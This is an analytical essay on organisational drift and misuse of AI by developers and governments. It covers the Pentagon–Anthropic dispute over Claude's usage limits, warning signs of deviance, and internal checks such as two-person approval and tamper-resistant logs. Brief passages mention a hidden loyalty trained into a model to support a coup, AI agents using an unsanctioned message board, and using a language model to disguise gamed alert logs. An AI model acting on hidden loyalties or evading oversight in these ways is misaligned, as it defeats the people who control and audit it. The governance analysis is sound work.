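Anthropic set limits on military use of its model Claude in advance. Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* (Vincent, 2026). The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention.

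The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

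Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

#### What each side argues

The government's case starts from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president who fights wars badly but not a company's chief executive. Responding to the August ruling for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

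Officials also raised practical objections. One senior official told reporters that the scope of the two categories was unclear and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for technology, said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time to request an exception. If so, that would be a serious problem in a military emergency.

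Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that the Pentagon can already collect large amounts of personal information, from social media posts to concealed carry permits. A model might assemble such records into profiles of a whole city in days, a task that would take a person years.

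Much of this is compatible. A supplier can refuse to sell something without setting military policy if the government can buy it elsewhere, and the government can change supplier without punishing anyone. The conflict is sharper when a supplier wants to keep supplying military systems on its own terms, or when the government imposes penalties well beyond ending the contract.

#### The rulings so far

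Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description. The company could not see or shut down a deployed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

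The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a full account of the opinion. The majority held that the second law, passed in 2018, covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

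Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceit and subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That danger is real, since the majority's reading could cover any supplier with a usage policy the department dislikes. The majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could cause important operations to fail is also reasonable (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

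On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials supported the request. As of 20 November the court had not decided, though Morse thought it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court decides, both the designation under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling against the other measures stand.

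#### The grid applied to the dispute

Michalowski and Kramer's grid can organise what is known about the conditions under which the department might misuse AI, either for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons too unreliable to be used within the laws of war.

| Level | Motivation | Opportunity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional environment | War with Iran; competition with rival militaries | Laws that allow agencies to gather and combine personal data; other suppliers willing to accept the department's terms | Constitution, courts, Congress and press; the penalties on Anthropic may discourage other suppliers from refusing |
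| Organisation | Hegseth's order of January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts | Models already on classified networks, where the developer cannot see requests | Military lawyers, testing before deployment; Anthropic's usage policy was only a contractual limit |
| Personal interaction | Leaders who described a supplier's limits as betrayal | AI that could replace analysts who might object | Conscience and professional duty; fear of seeming disloyal weakens both |

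The contract dispute is not evidence that the department misused Claude. The department may have wanted unrestricted terms simply to avoid delays and arguments. Neither ruling rests on a finding that the department used Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous killing, and Anthropic could not directly see how the department used its models. The department complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use.

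Most of the entries would also fit other defence ministries in wartime, including ones that obey the law, so they indicate where controls are weak but are little evidence of wrongdoing. The only deviance a court has found in this case is the government's treatment of Anthropic, and the two courts disagree about part of that.

### When the state makes its own conduct lawful

A company that breaks the law can lobby to change it, but a government may be able to change it directly. After the surveillance programme came to light, Congress authorised much of what the NSA had been doing, by 293 votes to 129 in the House of Representatives and 69 to 28 in the Senate. Revising laws is part of a legislature's job, and an open vote, unlike a secret legal opinion, gives opponents a chance to object.

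Robodebt suggests that the need to legislate can be an obstacle. Parliament could in principle have made averaging lawful, but the Royal Commission thought that changing the law retrospectively would certainly have met parliamentary and public opposition. Officials avoided that opposition by claiming no change was necessary.

The NSA's interception in 2002 was deviant under the statute then in force, and a later law does not change that. Conduct that the law permits from the start is harder to judge. In 2018 the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. Government agencies have since bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant, on the view that the ruling does not cover purchases. The constitutional protection against unreasonable searches is a norm that predates these purchases, but lawyers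 disagree about whether it applies to them.

A clause permitting "all lawful uses" is a less stable limit than it sounds, because it changes whenever the government changes the law or its own reading of the law, and the supplier may never see the new reading. A supplier bound by such a clause in October 2001 would have had to trust Yoo's opinion without being able to read it.

A supplier's policy can change as easily as a department's. In the month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it also dropped the strictest promise in its safety policy. Citizens have no vote on either decision. A statute that defined mass domestic surveillance by AI and said who may authorise it would be better than either kind of policy. It would bind both the supplier and the department, and a later government would have to repeal it in public.

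### A government that depends on its suppliers

The Pentagon relied on one frontier model in its classified work, which Michael called a mistake regardless of the dispute. Switching models is slow, according to Scientific American, because staff must remove each integration separately and any replacement must pass strict security reviews. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military kept using Claude in the Iran war after Trump's order. The order, however, allowed six months to phase it out.

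Still, the department was less dependent on Anthropic than this suggests. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A rich state with several domestic suppliers can clearly hurt any one of them, but a small country whose hospitals and tax office run on a single foreign company's models could not hurt that company. If the company stopped supplying the country's police over concerns about surveillance, it would be using the same power it could use to extract a tax cut.

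A supplier could also influence a government without withdrawing anything, because the government may not understand what it has bought. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that government lawyers called AI models too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would physical hardware. If that is right, replacing Anthropic would not solve the problem, because any supplier's model might contain a hidden loyalty that could support a coup.

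Using several suppliers protects a government if one suddenly withdraws, but it also makes suppliers a weaker check on the government. Suppose each supplier has a 50 percent chance of refusing a request, independently of the others. A ministry with one supplier is refused half the time. If it has four, all of them refuse only about 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). These odds are the same whether the ministry wants help with a lawful defence operation or a list of protesters. In practice, suppliers' decisions are not independent, and after what happened to Anthropic, the others have more reason to agree to requests.

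## Warning signs and how much each one tells

The conditions in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic are weak evidence of misuse because law-abiding defence ministries share most of them. A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in organisations that are drifting into deviance than in sound ones. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = share of drifting organisations with the sign ÷ share of sound organisations with the sign

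A sign with a ratio of 1 is worthless, however alarming it looks.

### What a sign is worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 organisations are drifting, and that a warning sign appears in 70 percent of drifting organisations and 30 percent of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 (these figures are invented). The sign then appears in 70 drifting organisations and 270 sound ones, so the chance that an organisation with the sign is drifting is 70 ÷ 340, or about 21 percent. That is about double the original 10 percent, but nearly four in five organisations with the sign are still sound, so the sign justifies asking questions but not punishing anyone.

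If a second sign had the same frequencies and were independent of the first, 49 drifting organisations and 81 sound ones would show both. Seeing both signs would raise the probability that an organisation is drifting to 49 ÷ 130, or about 38 percent.

A second warning sign adds less evidence when it shares a cause with the first. A release deadline, for example, can lead staff both to grant exceptions and to close alerts quickly, in sound companies as well as drifting ones. Suppose 70 drifting and 270 sound organisations have the first sign, and 90 percent of the drifting ones and 80 percent of the sound ones also have the second. Then 63 drifting and 216 sound organisations have both, so the probability that an organisation with both signs is drifting is only about 23 percent. Testimony can have the same problem. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether independent accounts by former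 employees of AI developers agree, but people who worked on the same team and read one another's posts are not fully independent.

The result also depends on the base rate. If 40 percent of organisations were drifting, the first sign alone would raise the probability of drift to about 61 percent. Two people who assume different base rates can therefore agree on how strong a sign a resignation is and still disagree about the company.

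### How organisations miss warnings

Turner used public inquiry reports to describe the incubation period before a disaster. In his account, an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions to match. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate, and people overlook or misread them until an incident exposes them. After the disaster and the rescue, the organisation revises its beliefs.

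Turner's cases include the 1966 disaster at Aberfan, in Wales, where a tip of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people. According to the University of Oxford, the official tribunal found that the National Coal Board had put one of its tips on springs shown on an Ordnance Survey map. Tips had slid before, though the board tried to deny it.

Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* lists five reasons why people fail to use warning information. Nobody may have it, or people may have it without appreciating what it means. It may be scattered among people who never put it together. Staff may not pass bad news up to senior managers, or the information may fit none of the organisation's existing categories. In all but the first case, an investigator may be able to find the information before the disaster, for example in separate complaints or in a report that stopped at a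 middle manager.

Turner thought these failures followed a pattern. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, quotes his remark that organisations coordinate decision-makers by getting them to agree to "neglect the same kinds of consideration". He added that powerful groups can specify which hazards they recognise. AI developers have this power over their own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats that twelve developers' policies cover, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It has no heading for misuse by the developer itself, although one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns help for state weapons programmes.

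The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, and traced the differences to what their leaders care about.

- **Pathological:** leaders care about personal power, so people hoard information or use it against rivals.
- **Bureaucratic:** leaders care about rules and departmental territory, so information goes through standard channels, which may be too slow in a crisis.
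- **Generative:** leaders care about the organisation's mission, so information goes to whoever needs it.

In the version of Westrum's typology in DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, pathological organisations punish people who bring bad news and bureaucratic ones neglect them.

Westrum also distinguished six ways an organisation can respond to an anomaly. It can suppress the news, isolate it, explain it away in public, fix the fault where it appeared, fix it everywhere, or inquire into its causes. A Massachusetts hospital chose inquiry in 1999, after finding 20 wrong diagnoses in an audit of 279 prostate biopsies. It announced that consultants would check about 6,000 more, and sent 88,000 letters to patients. OpenAI's response to its outage in July 2026 was closer to fixing the fault where it appeared, since staff rebuilt the compromised service but did not deal with the message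 board the agents were using.

Westrum's scheme changes how to read an organisation's incident count. The management scholar Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that reported errors differed about tenfold between the highest and lowest. Staff reported more errors where the nursing supervisor encouraged openness. Westrum thought the difference probably had more to do with how many errors staff reported than how many they made. A report of no incidents from a developer may therefore be a worse sign than a report of thirty.

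The evidence that generative organisations are safer is mixed, as Westrum conceded. An early study linked cooperation in intensive care units to lower mortality, but a follow-up did not confirm the link. Applying the scheme to misuse is also problematic because good information flow helps an organisation achieve its goals, whatever they are. A generative intelligence agency with an unlawful mission might therefore be better at carrying it out.

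### Eight signs and their innocent explanations

The table applies these ideas to AI, along with the theories of drift and production pressure.

| Sign | Mechanism | At a developer | At a deployer or agency | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions become standing practice | Each harmless exception is a precedent for the next | Waivers of a test or monitoring rule, renewed at every release | Temporary permission to use a tool that nobody withdraws | The rule was badly written |
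| Objectors have to prove danger | Production pressure raises the standard of evidence for a delay | Minutes of release decisions, replies to written objections | Emails about proposals to suspend a system | The objection repeats a point that staff have already investigated |
| Staff close alerts without inquiry | People have come to see the problem as routine | Alert logs and the reasons staff entered | Officials settle appeals one at a time and never look for a pattern | Most alerts are false, and full inquiries would swamp the team |
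| Safety staff leave or move under product managers | Fewer people can object, or their manager has a deadline to meet | Resignations, organisation charts | Compliance staff report to the head of the programme they check | Ordinary turnover, or a wish to involve safety staff earlier |
| Uses widen without fresh review | Each new use resembles the last approved one | Access to an unreleased model spreads from one team to many | A tool for summarising files starts to rank people | The earlier review covered the new use |
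| Legal opinions stay secret | People who could find the errors cannot read them | Staff who apply a safety commitment cannot see the advice on what it requires | A classified opinion authorises a programme | National security or legal privilege |
| Rules loosen after a rival's move | Competition makes caution look too costly | Dated versions of published safety policies | Procurement or testing standards change after another state adopts a system | The rival's release changed the actual risk |
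| Outsiders get restricted access | Nobody outside the group can question the practice | Limits on which records or dates evaluators may examine | Refusals of audits and information requests | Privacy, security or trade secrets |

Nobody has measured how common these signs are in drifting and sound organisations, so any ranking is a matter of judgement. Standing exceptions, a reversed burden of proof and uninvestigated alerts are probably the most telling, because they are steps in the drift itself. An investigator can also check the innocent explanations for them. For example, a standing exception might exist because the rule was badly written, but a sound organisation would eventually rewrite such a rule. NASA instead waived its launch constraint six times. The evidence for all three signs is mostly in minutes and logs that outsiders cannot see.

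Departures are much easier to see but harder to interpret. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that safety researchers at leading AI companies had publicly quit within a single week. A company with 200 safety staff and an ordinary turnover of 10 percent would lose 20 of them a year, and a few might well explain their reasons in public. More informative signs would be whether safety staff leave faster than other engineers, whether the company replaces them, and who their successors report to.

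A secret legal opinion may be a rare but strong sign of drift. Suppose that 10 percent of drifting organisations have one that they keep even from the staff who must act on it, compared with 1 percent of sound organisations. Finding one would then raise the probability of drift from 10 to about 53 percent, while finding none would lower it only to about 9 percent.

Secrecy towards the public is weaker evidence than secrecy towards colleagues. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but did not publish it. A government could have a good reason to withhold such a framework, since a developer that knows what the tests contain can train a model to pass them. Keeping Yoo's opinion on surveillance from the NSA's own lawyers was harder to justify.

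### Evidence from workplace safety

Research on workplace accidents provides good evidence that signs this soft can predict harm. Safety climate, which researchers measure with surveys, is employees' shared perception of how highly their organisation prioritises safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.24 between a group's safety climate and its later injuries. Perceived management commitment to safety predicted injuries somewhat better, at −0.30, and was the only part of safety climate whose link to later injuries was consistent across studies.

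Injuries also predicted later safety climate, with a correlation of −0.29, so a poor score may partly reflect accidents that have already happened. Beus and colleagues analysed the two directions separately, which many earlier studies had not done, but this left only 11 results on whether climate predicts injuries.

A correlation of −0.24 is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, a site with a below-average climate would have about a 58 percent chance of an above-average injury rate, against 42 percent for a site with an above-average climate. That likelihood ratio of about 1.4 would raise the probability of drift in the earlier example from 10 to 13 percent. The true relationship could be stronger if workers at badly run sites underreport injuries the most, because those sites would then look safer than they are. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up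 to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus.

Survey results also go out of date. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, linked 7,467 survey responses from 42 sites of a chemical company to more than 14,000 incident records. Safety climate predicted the more severe incidents for only three months. Had they counted incidents by the year, as is common, they would have found that it did not predict them. This was one company, but AI developers change at least as quickly as chemical plants, so an annual survey would probably miss a lot.

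Evidence from safety surveys does not transfer easily to misuse, because workers answering them describe dangers to themselves, whereas misuse typically harms outsiders. Staff at a benefits agency could honestly rate their managers highly while the agency wrongly cut off thousands of people's benefits. The nearest evidence on misconduct is also weaker. In McKendall and Wagner's study of industrial firms, ethical climate predicted serious violations only in combination with other factors.

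Research on these warning signs at AI developers has barely begun. Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as primarily conceptual rather than empirical. A conventional study would need about 130 organisations to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.24, but only a handful train frontier models. Comparing teams within a developer, as Bergman and colleagues compared sites within one company, would be more practical, but the developer would have to agree.

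### What scorecards of AI companies measure

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

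Of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, ten concern information sharing and only four concern governance and accountability, the area closest to organisational deviance. The experts could see published policies and some public conduct. For example, they marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, even though its whistleblowing policy was reasonable. But they could not see how staff handle exceptions or alerts. The survey helps a little, though it relies on companies to describe themselves. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies did not take part until the December 2025 edition.

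The July edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, largely for its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. By then an OpenAI team had already seen the agents' message board, which the experts could not have known about, and the Hugging Face breach followed in July. The case shows that a scorecard built from public documents can easily measure how many tests a company runs but not whether it keeps them under control.

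Two of the index's findings correspond to signs in the table. One is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some citing competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary safety system has begun to erode. It may have, but the four companies compete with one another, so their decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The other is that the same companies gradually reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. The reversals are public, but it is much harder to tell whether each new military use got a fresh review.

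Checklists of published policies can include features that every company has, which cannot distinguish a drifting company from a sound one and so have a likelihood ratio of 1. METR's December 2025 comparison found that all twelve policies included accountability measures and a process for updates. Conditions for halting development are more informative because only eight of the policies set them, but two months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt.

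Other indexes grade models instead of companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one that measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its scores are relevant to misuse by customers but are little help in judging the developer, which can use a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

A scorecard is hard to test by comparing companies' grades with their later incidents, because some companies report incidents more openly than others. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the institute's index and have also published detailed reports of their own models' misbehaviour. As with the hospital units Edmondson studied, the companies with the most reported errors may be the ones most willing to report them.

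### Signs that look obvious afterwards

After a disaster, investigators can nearly always find warnings. The American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that they examine only systems that failed, so they learn how common a sign is before failures but not how common it is when no failure follows. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly by using knowledge they did not have at the time.

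Suppose an investigator reads the records of 40 releases, two of which led to serious incidents, and finds that staff granted exceptions before both of those releases and before 30 of the other 38. The likelihood ratio is 100 percent divided by 79 percent, or about 1.3, so an exception is only weak evidence that a release will lead to a serious incident.

The objection is valid against most lists of warning signs, including the table above, which draws heavily on disasters and scandals. Such signs can still be useful, because an organisation can choose them in advance, define each one precisely enough to count, and apply them to a random sample of decisions before anyone knows the outcomes. The reviewers should not know which releases later went wrong. Even then, two incidents are far too few for a reliable estimate, so near misses would have to be counted too.

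### When organisations know the signs

Once an organisation knows what inspectors look for, it can remove the sign without fixing the problem. For example, staff who must give a reason for closing each alert can paste in the same sentence every time. They could hide this by using a language model to write a different plausible reason for each alert.

Suppose gaming reduces the share of drifting organisations that show the first example's sign from 70 to 40 percent, while the share of sound organisations that show it stays at 30 percent. Seeing the sign would then raise the probability of drift from 10 to only about 13 percent. Its absence would also be less reassuring, because the probability of drift in an organisation without the sign would rise from 4.5 to nearly 9 percent.

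Keeping the signs secret so that organisations cannot hide them would be a poor solution, because staff could not use them to recognise drift in their own work. Some attempts to avoid a sign also improve how an organisation works. For example, a company might start answering every safety objection in writing only to look good, but its managers would still have to record why they overruled someone.

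Warning signs are more informative when they are hard to fake or come from records that the organisation does not control. A developer cannot fake a delayed release without delaying it. An agency can write whatever it likes in its own alert log, but it does not control a tribunal's count of successful appeals against it.

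## Checks inside AI companies and agencies

An organisation can notice every warning sign and still carry on if nobody has both the power and a reason to stop it. Structural checks limit an organisation whatever the character of the people in it. Barkett and colleagues recommend several for AI developers, and Stix and colleagues add controls on how developers use their own models. Public agencies could adopt most of these checks.

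| Check | What it counters | At a developer | At a public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who can stop work | Production pressure | The head of safety reports to a board committee, which also sets the safety budget | A review office outside the programme can suspend a system |
| Positive evidence of safety | False assurance from past success | Each new model needs its own evidence, however well the last one behaved | Officials show that a tool's output proves what they will use it to prove |
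| Written answers to objections | Structural secrecy | A named executive must reply before a release | Legal advice and the reply to it go to the minister together |
| Pre-mortems | Risks that nobody has spelled out | Staff imagine a scandal and work out what led to it | Staff imagine what a later government might do with the system |
| Two-person approval and secure logs | Small groups acting unseen | Both apply to models with reduced safeguards | Both apply to searches for named people |
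| Equal safeguards inside and outside | Exceptions that become routine | Staff use the version customers get unless a task requires another | The agency keeps the commercial version's refusals and monitoring |
| A governing body above management | Leaders who ignore the other checks | A board, trust or foundation can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | A minister or statutory board can do the same to the agency's head |

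### The power to stop work

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. OpenAI's reporting lines seem to have moved in the other direction. In July 2026 it merged safety with research under a new vice president as its head of safety left, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The merger may involve safety staff earlier, and research is separate from the product line, but researchers also work under deadlines.

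A company's power to stop a launch is of little use if it cannot afford the delay. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that before a company approves a launch, its finance chief should model a 90-day delay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has in effect already given up that power.

Even a well-funded head of safety may hesitate to stop a release, because most justified stops look like mistakes afterwards. Suppose a release has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a month of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth a delay that costs $50 million. But in 49 cases out of 50 the release would have gone well anyway, and the head of safety will seem to have wasted $50 million. A board that wants its safety staff to use their power to stop releases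 has to judge each stop by the evidence available at the time.

A public agency's review office also needs authority over whoever runs the system. In Robodebt, the lawyers who advised against income averaging worked for one department, and a different department ran the scheme.

### Evidence, objections and pre-mortems

Barkett and colleagues' second proposal is for developers to treat earlier successful releases as "precedent rather than proof" and gather new safety evidence for each generation of models. The same rule would have required the government officials running Robodebt to check some of the debts calculated from averaged income against real payslips before sending any letters.

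No one can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. At Anthropic, according to Sharma, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If their case relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create, both the board and an independent trust must approve it. The extra approval is useful here because this argument could let every developer lower its standards in turn. For other releases, one of the people judging the evidence is the chief executive, who has the most responsibility for the company's commercial success.

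Barkett and colleagues also want safety objections to get a written reply and to reach someone outside the management chain that is under pressure. This would make it harder for an objection to get lost before it reaches senior managers, as the analysis of cold joints did at NASA. The US State Department has had such a procedure, the Dissent Channel, since 1971. In 2017 about a thousand diplomats used it to oppose President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary replied that they should "get with the program" or leave. A right to a reply doesn't allow staff to block a decision, and it may not protect those who use it.

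Organisations can also avoid creating the record that a check depends on. In 2018 a law firm advised Australia's Department of Social Services that income averaging was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft. A procedure that begins only when someone files a final document gives organisations a reason to leave documents in draft.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 shows how unclear rules can discourage objections. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within its norms, and that the company was still writing its policies on working with outside investigators while that work was under way. They denied leaking to the press. One of them had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and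 says she reported it within minutes. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is only their side, and OpenAI may have had good grounds. But even if the dismissals were fair, employees who cannot tell which conduct will get them fired will probably raise fewer objections. One remedy would be for a board committee to review the dismissal of anyone who has recently filed an objection.

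In a pre-mortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why. Barkett and colleagues recommend it because describing the chain of decisions behind a failure forces people to state risks they had accepted without saying so. A 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington gives this some support. People wrote longer explanations, with more specific events, for an outcome they took as certain than for one that was only possible. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future made little difference, so "assume it has failed" seems to be the useful part of the instruction. The experiment did not test whether projects turn out better as a result.

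To anticipate misuse, a police force might imagine that its new system has produced a list of protesters, then work out who requested it, who approved it and which analyst would have refused to compile it before the system existed. This exercise could help people who want to avoid causing harm. It would not have helped at Volkswagen, where managers went ahead even though engineers had described the problem in writing.

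### Controls on powerful internal uses

Stix and colleagues propose that developers limit each person's access to their most advanced internal systems to what that person needs for their work. One internal body would oversee decisions about internal deployment, while another would monitor use and enforce the rules. Before staff start using a model, developers would also write a system card describing its abilities and safeguards. They would share the card with selected staff and government agencies. At present, developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, which may be long after internal use began.

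Two-person approval makes it harder for one insider to act alone, for example to train a hidden loyalty into a model. The strength of this protection depends on who chooses the second person. Suppose 10 percent of 50 eligible staff would approve an improper request. If a computer picks the approver at random, the request has a 10 percent chance of getting through. If the requester chooses and knows the staff well, they can pick one of the five people who would agree. Two-person approval is also less effective against organisational deviance than against a rogue employee, because both people work for the organisation and may want the same result.

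A tamper-resistant log can give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code changes and no longer fits the later ones. The operator could hide the change by recalculating every later code, so someone outside its control needs to keep a copy of a recent code. Even then, the log contains only what passes through it, so a person who runs a copy of the model on another machine leaves no entry.

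Someone also has to review the logs to find misuse. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused surveillance systems, several of them to look up partners or former partners. Some of these cases came to light only because the employee confessed. These employees acted for their own purposes, and an agency has less reason to search its logs for misuse that serves the agency's goals.

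Under equal safeguards, a developer's own staff would normally get the same filters and monitoring as customers. Some exceptions are necessary, such as when OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills. Each exception could have an end date and a named owner, so that someone has to justify renewing it. Equal safeguards are only a minimum, because a model more capable than anything on sale may need stronger ones.

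### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

The checks described so far need senior managers' consent unless someone above them can require the checks. At an agency, that person is often a minister, who may want what the agency is doing. AI developers have tried less common arrangements.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it could not run the company without the staff and money that he could take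 elsewhere.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, on advice from an internal group.

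The foundation is less separate from the company than this suggests. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline for adding a second director who is not on the company's board. He is a non-voting observer on that board.

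In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether managers respect the committee's power to halt releases or whether that power goes unused. This power would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the main model involved was still in testing. However, the committee can also require changes to safety procedures.

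Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, and the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. The trustees hold no shares. In October, one of the five trustee seats was vacant. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left it in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that this affected his decisions as a trustee, but trustees who can hope for a job at the company are not fully independent of it. Barring trustees from working for the company for several years after they leave the trust would be a simple remedy.

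A vacancy can also remove a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-member board in early October, before the share sale. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie.

Outsiders would also find it hard to make the Trust do its job. Sharma notes that shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* cites Reuters as putting Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so 10 percent of even part of the company would cost many billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties it is supposed to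 bind.

Investors may be able to remove the Trust's power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes terms under which a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) described a similar power in June, before Anthropic filed its new terms.

The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, and two of its appointees, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But choosing directors when relations are good is much easier than overruling a chief executive. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model does not show whether the Trust could overrule Amodei, because he announced the delay himself.

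### Can culture make up for complexity and politics?

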